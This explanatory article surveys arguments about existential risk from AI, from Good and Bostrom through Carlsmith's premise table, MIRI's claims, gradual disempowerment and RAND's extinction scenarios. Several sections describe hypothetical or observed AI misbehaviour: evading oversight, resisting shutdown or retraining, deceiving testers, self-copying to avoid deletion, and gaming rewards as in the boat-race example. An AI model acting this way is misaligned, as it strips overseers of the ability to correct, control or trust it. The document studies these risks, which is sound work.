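# Existential risk from AI: the arguments, the objections, and how health and policy bodies have received them

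## What is existential risk from AI, and how did it reach policymakers?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Mathematicians voiced early versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and philosophers developed it into a detailed argument after 2000. It reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement about it. The idea remains controversial. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, reports that a growing number of research leaders think human-level AI is feasible within decades or even years, and that many research leaders consider an AI-caused extinction highly unlikely.

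### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person fares). For example, a stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

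"Terminal" here covers more than death, and depends mainly on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A similar empire that ruled the whole world and never fell would count as existential, even if nobody died of it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a 2026 paper on emergency response, lists a comparable outcome for AI, in which people might survive but humanity would be locked into complete marginalisation indefinitely.

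Extinction risk, the risk that every human dies, is narrower than existential risk. In Bostrom's AI example, someone gives a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that humanity survives, and nuclear war is the standard example. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one modelling team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. They also cite another team's model, which has less soot and milder effects. They consider such a war a credible global catastrophe but unlikely to cause extinction directly, since about 3 billion people would survive even under the higher estimate. A health ministry could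 likewise accept that AI might help someone start a terrible epidemic and still reject the claim that the epidemic, or anything else AI does, would kill everyone.

Authors do not always distinguish between the terms. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins use "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably in their review, and they note that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. Laws set their own thresholds for catastrophe.

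In Bostrom's usage, a risk needs only some probability given what is known at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Calling something an existential risk therefore describes how bad the outcome would be and means that nobody can rule it out, but does not indicate how probable it is.

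### The vocabulary of AI risk

Most versions of the argument concern systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

That level is rising fast. By February 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In May, an internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946 (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration: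 The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that by October the company's agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were completing 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system need not be hostile. In the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins connect most directly with extinction, a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals evades human oversight that interferes with its goals, then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. People die because its goals give no weight to their survival.

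Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it, though researchers define the term slightly differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it where there is "no clear path to regaining control". The definition that Bengio and colleagues use also includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that there is no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. California's Senate Bill 53 nevertheless includes loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers should report, and a European Union code of practice classes it as a systemic risk.

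Malicious use means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example to design a pathogen or attack a computer network. The AI may do exactly what its user wants, so better alignment with users would not help. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than about people, groups or states using AI against their enemies. The two dangers can overlap, since someone could knowingly release a highly autonomous system that nobody can then recall.

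Bengio and colleagues cover malicious use and malfunctions in separate chapters of their report, which experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on. They place loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary reliability problems. This makes the subject easier for an engineer or a civil servant to handle than Bostrom's list of ways the world could end.

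### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

The worry predates modern AI methods. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes a 1951 warning by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who asked where people would stand if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. Turing thought that even if people could keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

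In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker with Turing at Bletchley Park, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good's argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could become very slow, and much of the later dispute concerns that possibility.

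Writers who quote the passage usually stop at Good's remark that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* includes the condition that follows, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was still an optimist in 1965, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

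Bostrom's 2002 paper treated AI as one danger among many. He ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. Scenarios as speculative as the simulation help explain why many scientists long saw the subject as philosophy.

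Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed how existential risk from AI was regarded. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review, summarises the book's central claim that the default outcome of developing superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic, so its design and governance need great care. Critics in the press responded by pointing to the limits of AI at the time. Brundage thought they had missed the point, since keeping such systems safe might be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research, including $1.5 million towards a centre led by Bostrom. In January 2015, Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research into making AI safe and beneficial.

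Brundage accepted that the risk deserved study but thought the book had not settled whether one project could race ahead of the rest of the world. He cited three people who had doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, already a prominent AI scientist, suspected that growing complexity might stall progress. Eight years later Bengio signed both of the public appeals of 2023, and he now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Neither appeal relies on an intelligence explosion, so he could sign both without giving up his earlier doubt.

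### The two appeals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the earlier appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It gathered 31,810 signatures, but the six months passed without the pause. The letter raised fears of machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The precedents it cited for stopping a technology all came from biology and medicine: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics.

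The second appeal, on 30 May 2023, asked for much less and drew a more powerful group of signatories. It came from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, and consisted of a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as opening up discussion and showing experts who take the most severe risks seriously how many others do too. The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed on all four could sign it. For the same reason, it is evidence of what the signatories believed but adds nothing to the argument for existential risk.

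The signatories included the following:

- Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook;
- the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei);
- professors at Chinese universities, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University;
- people with experience of government, such as the US congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs;
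- academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, carries the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline compares the size of the two dangers, while the statement compares only the priority they deserve.

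The statement's mention of pandemics let health bodies think of AI as one of the rare, worldwide dangers they already plan for. Few of them have expertise in machine learning, but they routinely prepare for pandemics, and in May 2023 they were just emerging from COVID-19. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, drew the same parallel in the press release, saying that "pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Some doctors had already raised AI as a threat to human existence in a *BMJ Global Health* paper earlier in May.

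The parallel is weaker as evidence. Epidemiologists have a record of past outbreaks, such as the 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, but there is no comparable record for AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction. On their account, then, the statement lists an extinction risk beside two dangers that mainly threaten catastrophe rather than extinction, and the phrase "societal-scale risks" is broad enough to include both. A health agency can therefore agree that AI belongs on that list without accepting that it could cause human extinction.

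Governments took up the subject within six months. They met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked, and their declaration led to the report that Bengio chairs. In September 2026, ABC News reported that several AI executives had endorsed slowing the technology down for safety reasons. The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, dismissing the extinction arguments as "sci-fi". It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest at how AI companies were handling the danger, admitting that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. This raises the questions of whether the argument is sound and how the institutions that took it up have judged it.

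## Why do some researchers expect humans to lose control of advanced AI?

These researchers expect companies to build AI systems that plan and act more effectively than people do, and they expect training to give some of those systems aims that nobody intended. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any aim, so the systems would tend to do both. Competition would push developers to release them early, and beyond some point people could no longer correct the mistake. The argument does not depend on AI being conscious or hating people.

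Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the others. Each step needs its own case and could be false.

### Capable systems that pursue goals

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The systems that worry him have three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to show what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A chess program plans well but lacks the third property because it models only the board.

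Carlsmith argues that many AI systems of similar ability could leave humans without power, just as humans have power over chimpanzees without any one person ruling them. He does not assume that a single machine takes over the world or that Good's intelligence explosion occurs, so doubts about runaway self-improvement weaken his argument only to a limited extent. He does think fast progress would be more dangerous, because people would have less time to learn from failures.

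Companies have reason to build such systems because customers want work done, not just advice on how to do it. Carlsmith adds that training one general planner may be the cheapest way to automate many different jobs. A system might also learn to plan even if its developers train it for something else, such as predicting text.

In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the issue for two decades, makes the stronger claim that finishing a long task in a world full of obstacles is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing towards a win. "Goal" here describes how the program behaves and implies nothing about feelings.

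This part of the argument holds only if valuable work requires planners of this kind. Carlsmith would be substantially reassured if collections of narrow tools could do the same work at the same cost. OpenAI's researchers now give AI agents several-hour tasks, so at least one leading developer finds planners useful.

### Aims that nobody intended

Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing goals into it. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. An automatic process then adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely, and repeats this billions of times. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares the process to growing a plant, which a person can do with water, soil and sunlight while knowing little about its DNA.

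Training that rewards a model for its behaviour may not settle its aims, because many different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* bases much of its case on this problem. A model that aims to help people and one that aims to win their approval may give identical answers in training, then behave differently once deception becomes the easier way to win approval.

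Small versions of the problem are common. Carlsmith describes an AI system that developers rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. People trained another system to grasp an object by rating its attempts, and it learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping. Such faults are usually easy to fix in weak systems, but Carlsmith worries that they become harder to foresee as systems find solutions that people would not think of.

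MIRI supports the point with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food rather than a desire to pass on genes. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the analogy, which is that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to prevent the mismatch.

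A company can discard a model that misbehaves in testing, so the argument needs more than imperfect aims. Carlsmith's premise is that it is much harder to build systems that never seek unintended power in the situations they actually meet than to build systems that do seek it but still look attractive enough to release. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek unintended power in any possible situation, but he found the premise's narrower comparison much harder to think about. Penalising every visible attempt to gain power might remove most of the tendency. It might also teach a model to avoid only the attempts that people would detect, just as a child punished for lying may learn to lie more skilfully.

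That kind of concealment requires more of the model. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which builds on Carlsmith's premises, separately lists the requirement that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers have since looked for this awareness, and for deception, in real models.

### Why almost any aim might lead to power-seeking

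Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final aims would have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Carlsmith gives Bostrom's list of these steps, which draws on earlier work by the researcher Steve Omohundro:

- staying in operation;
- keeping its present aims;
- improving its own abilities;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Most of the list is common sense about planning. A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct. Its reason for keeping its present aims is less obvious. Suppose a system aims to produce as much steel as possible, and its developers want to retrain it to protect rivers. Less steel would be produced if it protected rivers instead, so the retraining is a bad outcome by its current standard. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) applied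 the same reasoning to resources, arguing that artificial agents would have no inherited lust for power, but that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, including those that humanity now uses.

The classic argument combines this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates the argument with Bostrom's superintelligent paperclip maker. Greater intelligence does not lead the machine to question its goal, and it might kill people to stop them from switching it off.

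In a harmless example from an OpenAI experiment, two teams of AI players learned to compete for resources that carried no reward in themselves. Researchers trained them to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. However, the researchers did not try to discourage this competition, so the result provides little evidence about systems whose developers penalise such behaviour.

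One objection is that most people do not devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If AI systems are similar, their good behaviour while power is hard to get is weak evidence of how they will behave once it is easy to get.

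Misaligned aims also need not lead a system to seek power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. People could suffer badly, but the system has not tried to take over more computers or resist correction. It might plan cleverly for its favoured town without considering plans that would gain it power. Carlsmith accepts that training could produce this pattern but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring options that its model of the world shows to be useful. He also says that abstract concepts may be misleading him at this step.

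*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states the further premise needed to predict extinction, which is that a wide variety of aims would favour strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. A model that copies itself to a second server to avoid deletion would be an example of instrumental convergence, but this would not show that killing people would serve the model's aims.

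### Early release and failed correction

Carlsmith expects that any dangerous systems companies release will be useful and seem well behaved. The company collects the profit while everyone shares the risk, and the least cautious developer pressures the others to be less careful. If a system's aims extend far enough into the future, it also has a reason to perform well in tests, since passing them gives it more influence. The premise fails if testing catches most of the problems, or if fear of lawsuits, regulation and personal harm makes executives careful, and Carlsmith takes both possibilities seriously.

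After release, people would still have chances to step in. A laboratory could shut down a system it noticed trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", failures in weaker systems that people notice and contain, but gives three reasons they might not be enough: recognising a problem does not solve it; more capable systems would fail less visibly, which could look like progress; and some developers would carry on regardless. He compares this with climate change, where emissions kept rising even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were forming a consensus by the 1980s.

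But countries have also held back technologies before. The United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and countries have largely refrained from human cloning. An AI system that sought power would also face practical limits. It would need computing power, money, factories and often human helpers. It would have to get them without attracting attention, and defenders would have AI of their own.

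Engineers usually find the limits of a machine by testing it until it breaks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that nobody can ethically do this when the failure could harm a whole civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

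The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The formula is only shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed unit. According to the paper, a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because people might have started with a large margin of safety.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true, even if the premises are not independent.

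| Premise, by 2070 | Main reason it might be false | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | AI progress is too slow | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | Narrower tools do the work | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | Training and testing remove most power-seeking | 40% | 20.8% |
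| Some released systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | People heed earlier warnings | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | People contain the damage | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | AI systems create a good future anyway | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise requires far more harm than $1 trillion in damage. By Carlsmith's figures, $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. A disaster on that scale would be terrible, but governments, armies and hospitals would still function.

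Changing the inputs shows which premises matter most:

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Building such systems is certain to become possible (65% to 100%) | 7.9% |
| Building safe versions is probably much harder (40% to 80%) | 10.3% |
| The same change, and damage probably grows into permanent loss of power (40% to 80%) | 20.6% |
| Building safe versions is probably not much harder (40% to 10%) | 1.3% |
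| The same change, and damage rarely grows that far (40% to 10%) | 0.3% |

Rapid progress in AI raises the overall estimate only modestly, because Carlsmith already thought such systems would probably arrive by 2070. If one person doubles two of the other figures and another cuts the same two to a quarter, their overall estimates will differ by a factor of more than sixty. The two people could agree about how capable AI will become but disagree about how hard it is to make safe and how well the world would respond to a disaster.

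Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. With his other figures unchanged, certainty about the first two premises would have given only 9.9%, so he must have become more worried about at least one later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

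He also warned that the method could mislead. People hesitate to call any single claim nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. A shorter version with three premises also came to about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. He added that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The 5% was his own judgement, and he offered it mainly so that others could say exactly where they disagreed.

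### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are far more confident. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Lawfare). MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

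Adler stresses in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the claim is conditional and applies only if superintelligence is built. Carlsmith's 5%, by contrast, includes the chance that dangerous systems are never built. His 2021 figures imply a risk of about 10% if such systems are possible and developers have strong reasons to build them. This is a fairer comparison with MIRI's 90%, although Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent.

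Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, but that people will get only one try. Developers improve today's models by fixing them after they fail. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could prevent the fix, so the methods would have to work the first time, on a system unlike any before it. But if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, developers will have had practice, and "one try" exaggerates the difficulty. MIRI answers that many of the relevant problems appear only once a system is capable enough to be dangerous.

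*The problem* (2025), the version of MIRI's essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans. This proves little by itself, because training does not choose among possible goals at random. The argument also needs the claim that training shapes a model's outward behaviour but leaves its real aims largely to chance. Whether it does is again a question of how hard alignment is. Carlsmith was unsure about this, while MIRI is confident that alignment is hard.

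To explain why humans would lose, the book compares them to orangutans, whose forests people clear without ill will. Even an AI no cleverer than a human genius could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest. AI Frontiers reports that its authors distinguish "hard calls", such as predicting which moves the chess program Stockfish will make, from "easy calls", such as predicting that it will beat a human. However, chess gives both players equal pieces and fixed rules, while an AI system would start without an army or a power station of its own. Carlsmith considers it far from automatic that an AI seeking power would get it.

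Six premises must have an average probability of more than 98% for their product to reach 90%. Yudkowsky has argued that breaking a prediction into many stages makes it look less likely than it is. His objection has some merit, but such high confidence still needs support, and much of the support in the book comes from analogies with evolution, orangutans and chess.

### Losing control gradually

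In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control without any AI system rebelling. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human labour and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people would weaken both the dependence and people's ability to steer.

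Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Businesses serve ordinary people because those people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and businesses start to serve whoever holds the money. Firms that insist on human approval for each decision lose business to faster rivals. People might stay comfortable on dividends or state payments while their share of economic influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities, even while the economy grows.

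Governments also depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and mostly obey the law without force. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so need to listen to the public less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not, and AI surveillance could break up a protest before it began. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain them.

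The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most cultural material. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character with little prompting. This is far from machines controlling human culture, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm so far is small.

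People could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because many owners could each make a sensible choice to replace people, and the effects would add up. This argument assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly everything, including the jobs that have so far given them bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could follow, since keeping billions of people alive takes a large share of the world's resources, and people without influence might be unable to secure that share.

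### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt existential catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through many minor emissions that add up to a large total.

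Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but together they worsen one another until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed spreads from system to system. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much damage would be too much. Without such a threshold, nobody can tell an accumulative existential risk from a long series of serious but survivable problems.

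*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the two slow routes as "gradual loss of control", which has no single responsible agent and no defining event. Kasirzadeh's route ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, but on the route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might lose the ability to change course while crime fell and output rose.

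### Could owners, voters and the law change course?

The main objection to the gradual route is that people would act to stop it. Shareholders can replace managers, voters can replace governments, and parliaments can rewrite tax, labour and company law. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this objection, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that they picture a society moving towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

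People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, the prospect of mass replacement by AI could set off political movements long before the replacement happened. Jedlička finds this only partly reassuring, because he thinks the social conflict could itself be among the largest disruptions and the future could branch or reverse in ways that scenarios of steady change leave out.

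Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and discuss strikes, regulation and protest. They reply that the links between business, government and culture can spread harmful influence as easily as good influence. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against laws that would restrain it. They cite the tobacco industry, which shaped policy and public attitudes for decades. But this example also supports the objection, since many governments eventually restricted smoking.

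These researchers also argue that fixing a problem in one part of society can create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could again buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Voters who wanted to change the arrangement would have less bargaining power than earlier generations had. Meanwhile, companies, governments and individuals would still have reasons to hand more work to AI.

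This reply shows how the usual checks could fail, but not that they will. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have the most leverage before AI replaces them, so the outcome depends largely on whether they use it before then. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating work to AI does not in itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss of control becomes existential only if people have no realistic way of ever reversing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for disempowerment with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of national income that goes to AI rather than to workers or owners of capital.

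## Could AI, or people using it, physically cause human extinction?

Nobody has shown in detail how AI could kill every person, and researchers who have studied the problem think it would be extremely difficult, though they have not ruled it out. Engineered disease gets the most attention, partly because people could use AI to help create it. AI already helps beginners a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In the largest public laboratory trial, in mid-2025, it did not significantly improve their chances of completing the main steps in making a virus, but newer models give better advice.

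The arguments about loss of control mostly explain only how people would lose power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an argument that people would go extinct must also explain why attempts to intervene, adapt and survive would all fail.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

About 8 billion people live on Earth, in almost every climate. Michael Vermeer led a study of AI and extinction at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Simple arithmetic shows how complete the killing would have to be:

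| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

The last survivors would be the hardest to kill. A disease can spread by itself through cities and airports, but it may never reach people who have cut themselves off. News of a deadly pandemic would give many communities a reason to do so. If a disease killed everyone it infected but missed 1% of the population, about 80 million people would survive.

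Even the worst recorded epidemics fell far short of causing human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The same death rate worldwide would leave 800 million people alive. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

An attack could lead to extinction without killing everyone directly. RAND's researchers point out that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

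### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician looked for a scenario that would disprove this hypothesis. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

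Nuclear war came closest to confirming the hypothesis. The world's nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

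The team was less sure about engineered pathogens. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

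The third route was deliberate climate change. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it may disprove the hypothesis, but that it is unclear what AI would contribute. Somebody would also have to hide a huge industrial project from international monitoring.

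The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

The need for maintenance is a serious obstacle today. Data centres and power grids depend on human workers, so an AI that killed most of humanity would probably soon lose its electricity. Capable robots could remove this obstacle. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that a software update could be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI, though repairing a power grid would be much harder for them than causing damage.

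The first item on the list, intent, conflicts with MIRI's scenario, in which people die as a side effect of an AI's other aims. RAND has good reason to require intent, because each of its routes to extinction takes a long, deliberate effort to reach the last survivors. That reason applies best to an AI attacking a world that people still control. An AI that had already taken over would have much less need for secrecy or speed. It could change the environment over decades, and isolated communities could do little to stop it. RAND's findings therefore count against a sudden, secret extermination more than against extinction after a permanent loss of control.

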